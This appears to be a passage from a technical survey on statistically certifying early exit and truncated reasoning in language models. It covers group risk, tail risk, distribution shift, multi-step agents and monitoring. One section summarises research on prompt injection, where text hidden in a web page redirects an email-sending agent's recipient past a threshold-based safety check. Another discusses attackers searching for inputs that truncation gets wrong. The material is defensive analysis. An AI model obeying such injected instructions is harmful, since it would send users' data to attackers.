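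This guarantee limits false alarms about the signal but does not directly limit wrong answers. If a model repeats the same wrong answer for eight steps, stability has risen, so stopping is not a false alarm even though the answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues recognize this limitation and recommend a further calibration step for applications that need a strict bound on errors.

The rule can still be a good way to decide when to stop. Across 12 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, it reached 56.7% accuracy without the option to give up, using at most half of the tokens. The best version of Wang and colleagues' method reached 54.5%, and full reasoning reached 72.6%. An operator could treat different levels of the betting test as candidates and certify one with Learn then Test.

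### A learned rule against a fixed budget

Researchers usually measure the savings from early exit against full reasoning. Dong and colleagues argue that a stopping rule should also beat the much simpler method of giving every question the same token budget. A fixed budget needs no training and requires only one answer, and an operator can certify it in the same way as a stopping rule.

The learned rule has the model give a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints. A logistic regression estimates the probability that stopping is safe from eight features: two for how much reasoning the model has done, two for its confidence in the answer, three for how stable the answer has been, and one for how often words such as "wait" appear in the reasoning. The model stops reasoning when this probability exceeds a threshold. Stopping counts as safe if the provisional answer is right or if full reasoning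 would give a wrong answer, so the training target matches the lost-correct loss.

Dong and colleagues tested 15 combinations of four models and five benchmarks. For each, they split the questions in half at random 50 times, certified both methods on one half with α = δ = 5%, and measured the results on the other. The table shows the average percentage of tokens saved, with the fixed budget first and the learned rule second. The R1 models are smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

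| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 34.1 / 45.7 | 33.6 / 50.6 | 16.5 / 8.2 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 13.7 / 25.2 | 18.3 / 28.7 | 22.9 / 18.8 | 21.2 / 14.9 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 18.7 / 29.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 31.1 / 26.0 | 33.4 / 19.2 | 24.2 / 19.8 | 30.2 / 23.9 |
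| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4.0 / 11.0 | 4.7 / 19.2 | not tested | not tested |

Over all 15 combinations, the learned rule saved 22.7% and the fixed budget 20.5%, but the fixed budget saved more in eight of them. The learned rule looks useful in almost every combination when it is compared only with full reasoning.

Dong and colleagues jointly certified four stopping rules, each based on a single signal: confidence, entropy, stability or sudden jumps in confidence. The four saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer that more reasoning would have corrected, meeting a 5% limit requires a threshold so high that the rule rarely stops early.

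The learned rule does well on mathematics with the Qwen3 models because it combines signals. Removing the confidence features reduced its average savings by 9.7 percentage points, and removing the features for the amount of reasoning reduced them by 5.6 points. With only the best single group of features, the rule saved 22.2%, less than the fixed budget's 24.9%.

Even with full reasoning, the models get between 18% and 41% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, compared with 3% to 8% for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Cutting the reasoning short on these questions adds no risk, because the full model already answers them incorrectly. A fixed budget shortens all of them that exceed it, while the learned rule often lets them continue. Dong and colleagues attribute the fixed budget's lead to this difference. It accounts for more than half of the lead in three of the four models, but only 5.6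 of the 14.3 points with Qwen3-32B, where the rest comes from questions that full reasoning answers correctly. The confidence features seem to be part of the problem, since removing them increased the learned rule's savings on MMLU-Pro for every model.

Full reasoning also gets about 37% of GPQA-Diamond questions wrong, yet the learned rule saves more there. For one in ten of the GPQA-Diamond questions that full reasoning gets right, the provisional answer settles only after 5,835 to 7,524 tokens, compared with 2,048 to 3,072 on MMLU-Pro. A fixed budget has to be long enough for those questions, so it saves little on the others.

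Some of these differences are more reliable than others. When Dong and colleagues generated the reasoning again with two other random seeds, the learned rule's lead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, the fixed budget led for only two of the three seeds. In eight of the 15 combinations, the better method also changed at least once as the tolerance α rose from 5% to 20%.

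Certifying both methods and deploying whichever used less computation saved 23.7% on average, more than using either method everywhere. The choice of statistical test mattered more, since replacing the exact binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality reduced the learned rule's average saving from 22.7% to 0.9%.

### What provisional answers cost

The savings in the table assume that the server keeps the processed reasoning in memory, so a provisional answer adds only its own few tokens. Some services charge for resending the reasoning, both to ask for an answer and to resume afterwards. Dong and colleagues calculated the effect for GSM8K with Qwen3-32B. When a resent token cost 2.5% as much as a generated one, the learned rule still saved 44.5%, compared with 32.6% for the fixed budget. When it cost 25% as much, the learned rule with 14 checkpoints saved nothing, while the fixed budget saved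 23.6%.

On a server that did keep the reasoning in memory, average response times dropped in line with the number of tokens generated. The fixed budget helped most with the slowest requests because it cuts only long chains. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, nine in ten requests finished within 48 seconds under the fixed budget, 63 seconds under the learned rule and 139 seconds with full reasoning.

Fine-tuning a model to reason less can save more than either method. Compared with its base model, AdaptThink-7B saved 36.4% of tokens on GSM8K and 56.3% on MATH-500. The best certified rules on the same base model saved 19.6% and 24.9%. But AdaptThink lost 4.5% of GSM8K questions, which is too close to 5% to certify. If it lost that share of all 1,319 questions, the p-value would be about 0.2.

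### What a 5% tolerance permits

In the four combinations of a Qwen3 model with GSM8K or MATH-500, the learned rule's accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning, well within the 5-point drop that the certificate permits. But when the full model is nearly always right, a small drop in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B answered 3.2% of questions wrongly with full reasoning and 6.1% with the learned rule, so saving half of the tokens nearly doubled the wrong answers. The certificate would have allowed up to 8.2%. At a tolerance of 15%, the rule saved 68.9% of the tokens and answered 14.9% of questions wrongly.

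The certificate also depends on what counts as the full model's answer. Dong and colleagues use a short answer that they request after the complete reasoning, which makes early and final answers directly comparable. A user would normally see the response that the model writes by itself. For the Qwen3 models, the two were about equally accurate on most benchmarks. But R1-Llama-8B does much of its arithmetic in the response, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 79.0% with its own response and 66.0% with the short answer. A system that returned the short answer could meet the 5% limit and still be more than 13 points less accurate than the model that users had before. When Dong and colleagues used the model's own response as the reference, the learned rule overtook the fixed budget on GSM8K for both R1 models.

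All of these certificates compare answers, mostly short ones that a program can grade, and don't cover the reasoning text. In the ages problem, the model spent the second half of its reasoning confirming an answer it already had, and a rule that stops at 512 tokens removes that check without affecting the loss. An operator who wants people to be able to review such checks needs a separate loss for them, whether or not the written reasoning reflects the model's actual computation.

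Early stopping is harder to certify when a model takes actions. A system can discard a provisional answer, but it can't take back an email the model has sent or a file it has deleted. Two runs can also end with the same answer after taking different actions. To certify early stopping for such a model, an operator would have to include the effects of its actions in the loss and run the calibration tasks where those actions can do no harm. Wang and colleagues leave the use of risk control on such systems to future work.

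## What a bound on the average leaves open

If a certificate is valid and the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the risk is at most α. The losses may still fall mostly on one kind of input. With a 5% limit, they may include every input of that kind if it is rare enough.

### Groups of inputs

If a group makes up a share p of all inputs and has risk r, it adds p·r to the overall risk. When no loss is negative, the other groups can't reduce the total, so p·r ≤ α, which gives

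r ≤ α / p.

With α = 5%, a group that makes up 20% of inputs can have a risk of 25%, and a group that makes up 5% can have a risk of 100%. If one question in twenty is in Welsh, the truncated model could answer incorrectly every Welsh question that the full model gets right and still satisfy the guarantee. If improvements count as negative losses, gains in other groups can offset even larger losses.

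Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, measured this effect in AI agents that call software tools. A call to send an email has separate fields for the recipient and the body, and an attacker can try to change them by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. Text from the page may properly influence the body but should never set the recipient. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the safety check lets the change through. The check compares a suspicion score with a threshold, so it has the same calibration problem as early exit.

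Targets, the fields that determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on violations over all fields therefore permits violations in about 8% of targets. On the benchmark InjecAgent, a system calibrated to a 10% overall limit had violations in only 2.9% of fields but let through every attacked target.

A stricter overall limit is an inefficient way to protect targets. An operator who sees only the average loss of each call can't tell whether the violations are in recipients or in harmless text. To keep target violations below 1%, the operator has to assume that all violations are in targets and hold the overall rate to 1% × 12%, or 0.12%.

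Rahman and colleagues instead give each role its own threshold and limit. Across six models, attackers changed a high-risk field in 6.0% of attacked runs under the single threshold and in none under the separate thresholds. But agents completed only 9.9% of their tasks when the system rejected flagged calls, down from 27.4%. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so the agents could not recover from a rejected call.

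Rare roles are hard to certify separately. The data contained only about 91 credential fields, such as passwords, but certifying a 1% limit at δ = 5% requires about 300. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. Their certificate bounds the average violation rate across the pool, so the rate for credentials alone can still exceed the limit.

*Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) grouped questions by subject or difficulty and tried a separate threshold for each group when choosing between answering directly and reasoning at length. The table shows the results when the system estimated its uncertainty from token probabilities. The error gap is zero when every group stays within the limit.

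| Benchmark and limit | Overall error, single threshold | Error gap, single → separate (points) | Tokens saved, single → separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 5% | 3.1% | 1.0 → 0 | 56.9% → 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), 8% | 6.0% | 10.3 → 0 | 27.7% → 10.9% |
| GPQA, 15% | 11.2% | 0.3 → 0 | 8.7% → 13.8% |

Limiting the error rate in each group, rather than only on average, can reduce the savings when the groups matter for reasons other than savings. Suppose two groups are the same size, and direct answers are always right in one and wrong 10% of the time in the other. With a 5% limit on the average, the system can answer everything directly. With a 5% limit on each group, it has to reason through about half of the second group, unless its uncertainty score can pick out the wrong answers. Huang and colleagues argue that grouping never reduces the savings, which may be true of groups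 chosen to maximize them. But their proof assumes that the single threshold already satisfies every group's limit, which would make separate thresholds unnecessary. In their experiments, separate thresholds saved fewer tokens in six of nine combinations of benchmark and uncertainty score.

Their bound also relies on a normal approximation, which is unsafe for small groups. If no losses occur on a group's calibration inputs, the formula gives an upper bound of zero, however few inputs there are. An exact binomial test avoids this problem.

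The guarantees hold for each group separately. With ten groups and δ = 5% for each, the chance that at least one group exceeds its limit can be as high as 40%. Dividing δ by ten fixes this, but at α = 5% each group then needs at least 104 calibration inputs without a loss, compared with 59 for a single group. For a group that makes up 5% of traffic, collecting 104 inputs takes about 2,080 randomly chosen ones. Alternatively, the operator can use one threshold for everyone and require it to pass the test in every group. Then δ needs no division and 59 inputs per group are enough, but the hardest group determines the savings for every group.

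### Every input separately

An operator might want the limit to hold for each input, so that it covers even small groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why with a medical example, in which a doctor gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25, which a guarantee for each patient would rule out.

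Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can give such a guarantee without assumptions about the distribution. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, a method that covers the truth with probability 1 − α for almost every individual must produce ranges of infinite expected length, except for individuals whose exact features have a positive probability of recurring. A finite sample almost never contains the exact case in question, and without assuming smoothness, that case could behave quite differently from its neighbors. Prompts can repeat exactly, but most long prompts occur only once, so the difficulty is much the same in practice.

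Zeng and Jing (2025), in *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing*, study this guarantee for a system that chooses between a fast model and a full one. If the guarantee must hold at almost every input with an error level of 5%, the system may use the fast model with probability at most 5% wherever the fast model's loss is too high. This alone doesn't limit how often the system can use the fast model on inputs where it does well. But if the losses could follow any pattern, calibration data can't rule out a high loss on a new input, so the system has to treat almost every input as a possible failure and saves almost no computation.

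A more modest goal is to limit the risk in every group above a certain size. If a certificate limits the average risk to α·p, then the risk is at most α in every group that makes up at least a share p of the inputs, including groups nobody has thought of. For α = p = 5%, the overall tolerance becomes 0.25%, which requires 1,197 calibration inputs without a loss. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction ranges, no method with this guarantee can do substantially better than tightening the overall tolerance in this way.

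The operator therefore has to name the groups in advance. Zeng and Jing show that the groups may overlap if each is large enough and together they aren't too complex. A medical question in Welsh would belong to both the medical and Welsh groups, and Zeng and Jing's system would apply the more cautious of the two thresholds. This is safe with two models because sending another input to the full model never adds a loss. In a network with several exits, a higher threshold can add losses, so an operator would have to test the combined rule itself.

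### Inputs that exit early

Inputs that run through the full model have zero loss, so every loss comes from an input that exited early. If the overall risk is R and a share e of inputs exit early, the risk among those inputs is R/e. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions exit early, and for 40 of them this turns a right answer into a wrong one. The overall risk is 4%, which is within a 5% limit, but the risk among the early exits is 20%.

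*Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) found such differences in classifiers that read a stream of data and stop when they are confident. The loss was lost-correct, with α = 10% and δ = 1%. On the Crop dataset, a certified single threshold lost 8.6% of answers overall but 17.1% among the earliest fifth of the stops. On a dataset about walking, sitting and standing, the earliest fifth did better than average, losing 0.4% compared with 7.9% overall.

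Ringel and colleagues then designed a procedure that limits the risk among all inputs stopped by time t, for every t at once:

1. On half of the calibration data, go through the time steps from first to last. At each step, choose the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss among inputs stopped so far within α.
2. On the other half, test a version that may stop only at the last step, then one that may stop at the last two, and so on.
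3. Accept a version only if it passes a binomial test for every t at which it can have stopped, and end the search at the first failure.

On Crop, the loss among the earliest fifth of the stops fell to 5.7%. The classifier also read less of the stream, 45% on average instead of 58%, because each step had its own threshold. But for Vicuna-13B, a language model that answered multiple-choice questions about long texts, the procedure raised the average share of the text read from 48% to 83%, which removed about two-thirds of the savings. Even this guarantee covers all the stops up to a given time together, so the risk at a particular step can still be above α.

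*SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) aims to limit the error rate at each exit of an image classifier. The method trains every exit to imitate a stronger teacher model, then calibrates a separate threshold for each exit. Khazem presents this as a guarantee that the error rate among the images an exit accepts stays within the limit. On the image benchmark CIFAR-100 with a 5% limit, the observed error was 4.8%, and the classifier used 59% of its depth on average.

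In Khazem's theory section, the guarantee only limits how often a "confidence shortfall" occurs, meaning that an exit gives the correct answer a probability below the threshold. If the threshold is above 50%, every wrong early exit is also a shortfall, because the wrong answer has more than half of the probability, leaving less than half for the correct one. Limiting shortfalls at an exit to 5% of all inputs therefore limits wrong answers there to 5% as well. But if only 20% of inputs exit there, a quarter of those could still be wrong.

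Calibrating the exits separately causes another problem, because earlier exits change which images reach later ones. Suppose exit 2 would accept 500 of 1,000 images and get 25 of them (5%) wrong. Exit 1 has already taken 400 of those 500, including only 5 that exit 2 would get wrong. Exit 2 then answers the remaining 100 and gets 20 of them (20%) wrong. Khazem leaves a combined limit for all exits to future work.

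An operator can certify the risk among early exits by running the whole system at each candidate threshold and applying the binomial test only to the calibration inputs that exit early. At α = 5%, at least 59 inputs have to exit without a loss, so an exit rate of 20% requires about 295 calibration inputs. Testing usually goes from the highest threshold down, but hardly any inputs exit at a very high threshold, so the test fails for lack of data and the search ends immediately. The operator should instead use separate data to find a threshold where enough inputs exit, and start there.

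### Failures that are rare but serious

Some failures are unacceptable even at a rate of 1%, such as a truncated model giving instructions for a weapon that the full model would have refused to give. If n independent calibration inputs show no failures, the highest failure rate q still compatible with that result at confidence 1 − δ satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = δ, so q ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

If none of n test inputs fails, the 95% confidence upper bound q on the failure rate is about 3/n. Certifying a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inputs without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. Certifying 1 in a million takes about 3 million without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service with 10 million requests a day could still have 1,000 failures a day.

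The inputs also have to be independent, so 30,000 variations on 300 prompts provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate prompts. Grading is another obstacle. If an automatic judge wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 inputs, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 that people will have to check. Missed failures are worse, because they make the certificate invalid.

Testing only the inputs where failures can happen requires far fewer tests. Suppose failures can happen only on harmful requests, which make up 1 in 1,000. Testing 29 harmful requests without a failure certifies a failure rate of at most 10% on such requests, and so at most 1 in 10,000 overall. The overall bound requires knowing how common harmful requests are and assumes no failures elsewhere. Even this low overall rate would allow a model to comply with one harmful request in ten, which few operators would accept.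 Rahman and colleagues describe a certificate that covers only attacked fields and stays valid when the share of attacks changes.

### How bad the losses are

With a graded loss, very different systems can have the same average. In the table, one system has a small flaw in every output, and the other fails completely on 4% of inputs and is perfect on the rest.

| System | Average loss | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
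|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.04 on every input | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Loss of 1 on 4% of inputs | 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

A system that fails completely on a few inputs and one with smaller losses on many inputs are indistinguishable under a bound on the average loss. Jazbec and colleagues name control of quantiles and tails as a direction for future work on early exit. For quantiles, the existing methods are enough. To certify that at most 1% of inputs have a loss above 0.2, the operator defines a new loss that is 1 when the original loss is above 0.2 and 0 otherwise, then tests it with α = 1%. But the comparison between the two systems depends on the percentile chosen. At the 95th percentile, the system with complete failures looks better because its failures affect fewer than 5% of inputs.

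The average of the worst 5% takes into account how large the worst losses are. It can also be bounded through an ordinary mean. For any level t fixed in advance, the average of the worst share β of losses is at most

t + E[ max(0, L − t) ] / β.

With β = 5% and t = 0.2, an operator who wants this average to be at most 0.5 has to certify that the mean of max(0, L − 0.2) is at most 0.015.

Neither measure adds anything when every loss is 0 or 1, because all errors count equally. The operator first has to grade severity, for instance by giving a wrong drug dose a higher loss than a wrong date. Tail control also can't correct a poor loss function, because an error that the function misses, such as a dropped "not", won't appear among the worst 5%.

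### When the average is the right target

A bound on the average is enough for many operators. It suits tasks where errors cost about the same, someone can correct them, and only the total matters. Suppose a company uses a truncated model to sort a million support tickets, and each misfiled ticket takes 2 cents of staff time to fix. A lost-correct risk of 5% then costs at most $1,000. If truncation saves $3,000 in computation, it is worthwhile whichever tickets are misfiled. Dong and colleagues have this kind of operator in mind, one who pays for every token and decides on what share of questions the service may lose a correct answer. Search results, rough translations and drafts that a person will edit are often similar.

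In such cases, separate limits for each group can waste computation. On ZebraLogic, they reduced the tokens saved from 27.7% to 10.9%, which is a large loss if the groups are only puzzle sizes. The loss is easier to justify if the groups are patients with different diseases, because a patient who gets a wrong answer doesn't benefit from other patients getting right ones. The average risk also depends on the mix of groups, so it can rise when the mix changes even if the risk in each group stays the same.

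An operator can combine the two kinds of limit by certifying a 5% limit on average and a looser 10% limit for each of a few groups that matter most. Each of those groups needs only 29 calibration inputs if none has a loss, or 46 if one does.

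## When deployed inputs differ from the calibration inputs

A certificate covers inputs drawn in the same way as the calibration set, but traffic changes, for example when a service gains users in another country or a customer connects a program that sends longer questions. The threshold stays the same, but the risk may rise above α with no visible sign in the answers.

### How far the risk can rise

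Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the calibration distribution P, and q(x) its probability in the distribution Q that the system meets in use. L(x) is the expected loss on x at the certified threshold, a number between 0 and 1. The change in risk is

R_Q − R_P = Σₓ L(x)·(q(x) − p(x)).

Inputs that have become rarer add zero or less to this sum. An input that has become more common adds at most q(x) − p(x), because L(x) is at most 1. The risk therefore rises by at most the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the inputs that have become more common. This bound is the *total variation distance* between P and Q, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common.

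A 5% certificate and a distance of 0.2 guarantee a risk of at most 25%. The risk reaches 25% only if the fifth of the traffic that disappears never caused a loss and the inputs that replace it always do. If the new inputs replace a random fifth of the old ones, the risk is at most 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%.

Operators rarely know the distance, but they can find a lower bound on it by building a program that tells calibration inputs from deployed inputs. Given equal numbers of each, the best possible program is right a share (1 + distance)/2 of the time, so a program that is right 60% of the time shows that the distance is at least 0.2. Failing to build such a program doesn't show that the distance is small. The distance can also be close to 1 after a harmless change, for example if all users switch to another language that the model handles equally well, and the bound then allows a risk of 100%.

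With early exit, the risk also can't exceed the share of inputs that exit early, because inputs that run through the full model have no loss. The operator can read this share from the logs. If it is 12%, the risk is at most 12% under any shift.

### A change of task

Dong and colleagues certified stopping rules on one benchmark at α = δ = 5% and used them unchanged on another. Their four models and five benchmarks gave 44 ordered pairs. The fixed token budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% risk limit in 18 pairs. The average risk never exceeded 3.6% on the benchmarks where the rules had been calibrated.

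The table shows the risk for Qwen3-8B in percent, with the fixed budget first and the learned rule second. Rows and columns are ordered from the benchmark with the shortest reasoning to the one with the longest.

| Calibrated on (average reasoning tokens) | Used on GSM8K | AQuA | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,459) | 3.2 / 3.6 | 7.9 / 17.8 | 13.0 / 15.2 | 22.6 / 21.6 | 26.3 / 27.4 |
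| AQuA (2,564) | 0.4 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 2.8 / 3.4 | 5.5 / 9.3 | 9.3 / 6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (3,062) | 0.5 / 1.5 | 2.8 / 1.6 | 3.1 / 3.1 | 6.0 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 5.3 |
| MATH-500 (4,309) | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 2.5 / 2.9 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (6,809) | 0.0 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 0.2 / 1.8 | 0.6 / 5.8 | 1.8 / 1.1 |

A rule calibrated on short reasoning stops too soon on questions that need longer reasoning. Across all four models, 22 pairs of benchmarks went from shorter to longer reasoning, and the fixed budget exceeded the limit in 17 of them and the learned rule in 16. In the 22 pairs that went from longer to shorter reasoning, the fixed budget exceeded the limit in 1 and the learned rule in 2, but both rules were too cautious. The fixed budget saved 6.7% of tokens in these pairs, while one calibrated on the new benchmark would have saved 24.3%.

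The worst case was R1-Qwen-7B, which reasons for an average of 189 tokens on GSM8K and 2,767 on MATH-500. When calibrated on GSM8K and applied to MATH-500, the fixed budget lost 50.8% of all questions and the learned rule lost 45.0%.

The learned rule uses the provisional answers to each question, but this didn't make it more robust. The 26 pairs in which it stayed within the limit include two with a certified rule that never stopped early.

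Some of these failures would look like improvements to an operator who tracked only computing costs. With Qwen3-8B, the budget certified on GSM8K cut token use on MATH-500 by 70.9%, compared with 13.7% for a budget calibrated on MATH-500.

Dong and colleagues note that switching between benchmarks is a larger change than most services see. The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the risks of its parts, so the table also indicates the effect of smaller shifts. If a tenth of the questions sent to a GSM8K service came to resemble MATH-500, the fixed budget's risk would be 0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 22.6% = 5.1%, already above the limit. If a fifth did, the risk would be 7.1%, well below the 25% that the total variation bound allows. The same arithmetic applies when any high-risk group grows, or when the mixture of good and bad context changes.

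Repeating the certification on questions from the new benchmark brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs. Averaged over the pairs, the risk fell from 8.6% to 2.6% for the fixed budget and from 7.1% to 2.3% for the learned rule. The savings fell from about 31% for both to 20.7% for the fixed budget and 19.1% for the learned rule.

### When truncation changes later inputs

In a task with many steps, truncation can itself cause the inputs to shift. Suppose an AI agent fixes software bugs in runs of 50 steps, and the input to each step includes everything the agent has done so far. The operator records runs of the full model, compares the truncated model's choice with the full model's at every recorded step, and finds that they disagree 1% of the time. In use, the truncated model receives inputs like the recorded ones only until it first makes a different choice from the full model.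 If it opens a different file at step 3, steps 4 to 50 start from situations that the recorded runs may not contain.

If disagreements are independent across steps, the share of runs that diverge is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Without independence, it is at most 50 × 1% = 50%.

Many divergences are harmless, but a certificate for single steps doesn't cover the steps after a divergence. In the worst case, all of those steps are losses too. The chance that a run has diverged by step s is at most s%, so the expected number of lost steps in a 50-step run is at most (1 + 2 + … + 50)%, or 12.75. A risk of 1% per step on the recorded inputs could therefore become 25.5% per step in use.

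The operator should therefore certify whole runs. The truncated model attempts each calibration task from start to finish, with each step following from its own earlier ones, and each run gets a single loss, such as 1 if the full model completes the task and the truncated model doesn't. The guarantee then holds however the steps affect each other, as it does for the tokens of a generated text in CALM.

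At α = δ = 5%, certifying whole runs takes at least 59 runs without a loss, or 2,950 steps. Certifying single steps strictly enough to keep 95% of runs free of divergence would take about as many steps, because the limit per step would be about 0.1%. But those steps would have to be independent, and steps from the same run are not. Certifying whole runs also lets the agent take a different route to the same result. However, each candidate threshold needs its own runs.

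*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) addresses a related problem, caused by repeated checks, in the same way. It covers solvers for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Such a solver often finds the best solution early and spends most of its time proving that no better one exists. A neural network estimates how far the current solution is from the best one, and the solver stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. The solver may check hundreds of times, and each check is another chance to stop too soon, so Clarke and Stellato calibrate one threshold on complete solves to make the guarantee cover all the checks together. On six families of problems, this cut solving time by more than 60% while guaranteeing a solution within 0.1% of the best with 95% probability. Recorded solves are enough for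 this calibration because stopping a solver doesn't change what it did before, but calibrating an agent requires new runs because its early exits change what it does next.

Truncation can also change the inputs by making a service faster, since users may then send it more questions, or harder ones. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that an effective model should affect the world, in which case a shift can be a sign of success.

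### Inputs chosen to cause a loss

Suppose truncation turns a right answer into a wrong one on 2% of ordinary requests. An attacker who finds one of these requests can send it repeatedly, so the risk on the attacker's requests may be close to 100%. A larger calibration set would give a more precise estimate of the 2%, but it wouldn't make the failures harder to find.

Attackers may have only a small effect on the average loss. If they send 2% of requests and every one is a loss, a 5% limit rises to 0.98 × 5% + 2% = 6.9%. But the average is the wrong measure if an attacker needs only one success.

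Adding known attacks to the calibration set helps against attackers who keep using them. Others will look for new attacks once the threshold stops the old ones, and they may be able to tell from fast responses which inputs exit early. Even Rahman and colleagues' certificate for attacked fields, which allows for more frequent attacks, doesn't cover new methods.

Inputs designed to keep the model's confidence low do less harm, because they go to the full model and only increase computation. If a single loss would be unacceptable for some kind of request, the operator should turn early exit off for that kind. Attackers may then try to disguise their requests as another kind.

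### Remedies

The loss compares the truncated model with the full one, so the operator can't measure it from the served answers alone. The table compares the available remedies. In the table, "labels" means correct answers, which the operator needs only if the loss uses them.

| Remedy | Main assumption | New full-model runs or labels? | How long a violation can last unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
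| Reweighting | The loss on each input stays the same, and the weights are right | neither | indefinitely, if the weights miss the change |
| Refusing to certify | The operator's assumptions about the shift hold | neither | no violation while the full model handles everything |
| Monitoring | Audited inputs are a random sample of traffic | both, on audited inputs | depends on the size of the violation and the audit rate |
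| Anytime-valid updating | The distribution doesn't change | both, on every added input | indefinitely |
| Adaptive threshold | The loss is known soon after each audited input | both, on audited inputs | for a limited run of losses |
| Recalibration | Future inputs resemble the new sample | both, on the new sample | until the next recalibration |

### Reweighting the old losses

If a kind of input has become twice as common, its calibration losses should count double. With the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the new risk is

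R_Q = Σₓ q(x)·L(x) = Σₓ p(x)·w(x)·L(x),

so the average weighted loss on the old calibration set estimates it without any new runs.

This works only if L(x) stays the same. For disagreement, L(x) stays the same as long as x is the entire prompt and the operator doesn't change the model or its settings. For lost-correct, the right answers must also stay the same. No weight can make up for a kind of input that the calibration set lacks.

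Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration questions are in Welsh, and Welsh then grows from 5% to 52.5% of traffic. The Welsh questions get a weight of 10.5 and the other 950 a weight of 0.5. A common measure of how much information such a sample contains is the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (950 × 0.5² + 50 × 10.5²) ≈ 174.

The 1,000 weighted examples are worth about 174 equal ones, because more than half of the estimate depends on 50 questions.

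Formal guarantees can be much weaker than you would expect from this number. In the bound by Aldirawi and colleagues, the main excess term is proportional to the largest weight. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 inputs, it rises from 5.6 points to 59. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) derives a margin from the squared weights, and this margin is at least 20 points here for δ = 5%. Neither method could certify a 5% limit.

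When the weights are known, thinning the sample works better. The operator keeps each calibration input with probability w(x)/10.5, which retains all 50 Welsh questions and about 45 of the others. These roughly 95 questions are a random sample of the new traffic, so the exact binomial test applies. The test allows one loss if at least 93 questions remain after thinning.

Usually the operator has to estimate the weights by comparing old inputs with recent ones. Aldirawi and colleagues show that, for any fixed threshold and losses of at most 1, the estimated risk can be wrong by as much as the average error in the weights. An average error of 0.1 could therefore make the estimated risk 10 percentage points too low. They leave a finite-sample guarantee for estimated weights to future work.

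### Refusing to certify

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines when a certificate for new traffic is possible. The system must answer a required minimum share of the new questions automatically and keep the error rate among those answers below a limit. The operator has labeled examples of the old traffic and unlabeled examples of the new traffic. The procedure either certifies a threshold or refuses to certify one.

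Knowing only the largest possible weight is provably not enough. In one case, with both the error limit and the required share at 50%, no valid procedure can reliably certify the system, however much data it uses, even if the system meets both requirements with room to spare.

Liu and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into cells in advance and assume that the weight is constant within each cell. In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, a procedure with the exact weights issued certificates in 583 and one with estimated weights in 8, all of them correct. A plug-in method without a formal guarantee had statistically significant violations in 662. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the procedure issued no certificate.

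The procedure can miss a harmful shift that occurs within a cell. In a deliberately adversarial simulation, Liu and colleagues tied the weights to the losses within each cell. Their procedure certified systems that violated the limits, while the version with exact weights remained valid. The same could happen if an operator computes weights from question length and harder questions replace easier ones of the same length.

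When an early exit isn't certified, the system runs the full model instead. This is a reasonable default when the operator can't justify assumptions about how the deployed inputs differ from the calibration inputs.

### Monitoring for violations

To monitor the risk, the operator audits a random sample of requests. For each one, the system serves the early answer as usual but also lets the full model finish, and the operator records the loss. An audited request uses roughly the computation that its early exit would have saved, so auditing 1% of traffic gives up about 1% of the savings. If measuring the loss requires labels, obtaining them can be far more expensive than the extra computation.

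Timans and colleagues apply a betting test like the one behind the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound to these losses. Here the gambler bets that losses will exceed α, so each audited input multiplies the stake by 1 + ν(L − α), where ν is again the size of the bet. With δ = 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the risk never exceeds α, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts and however the inputs change.

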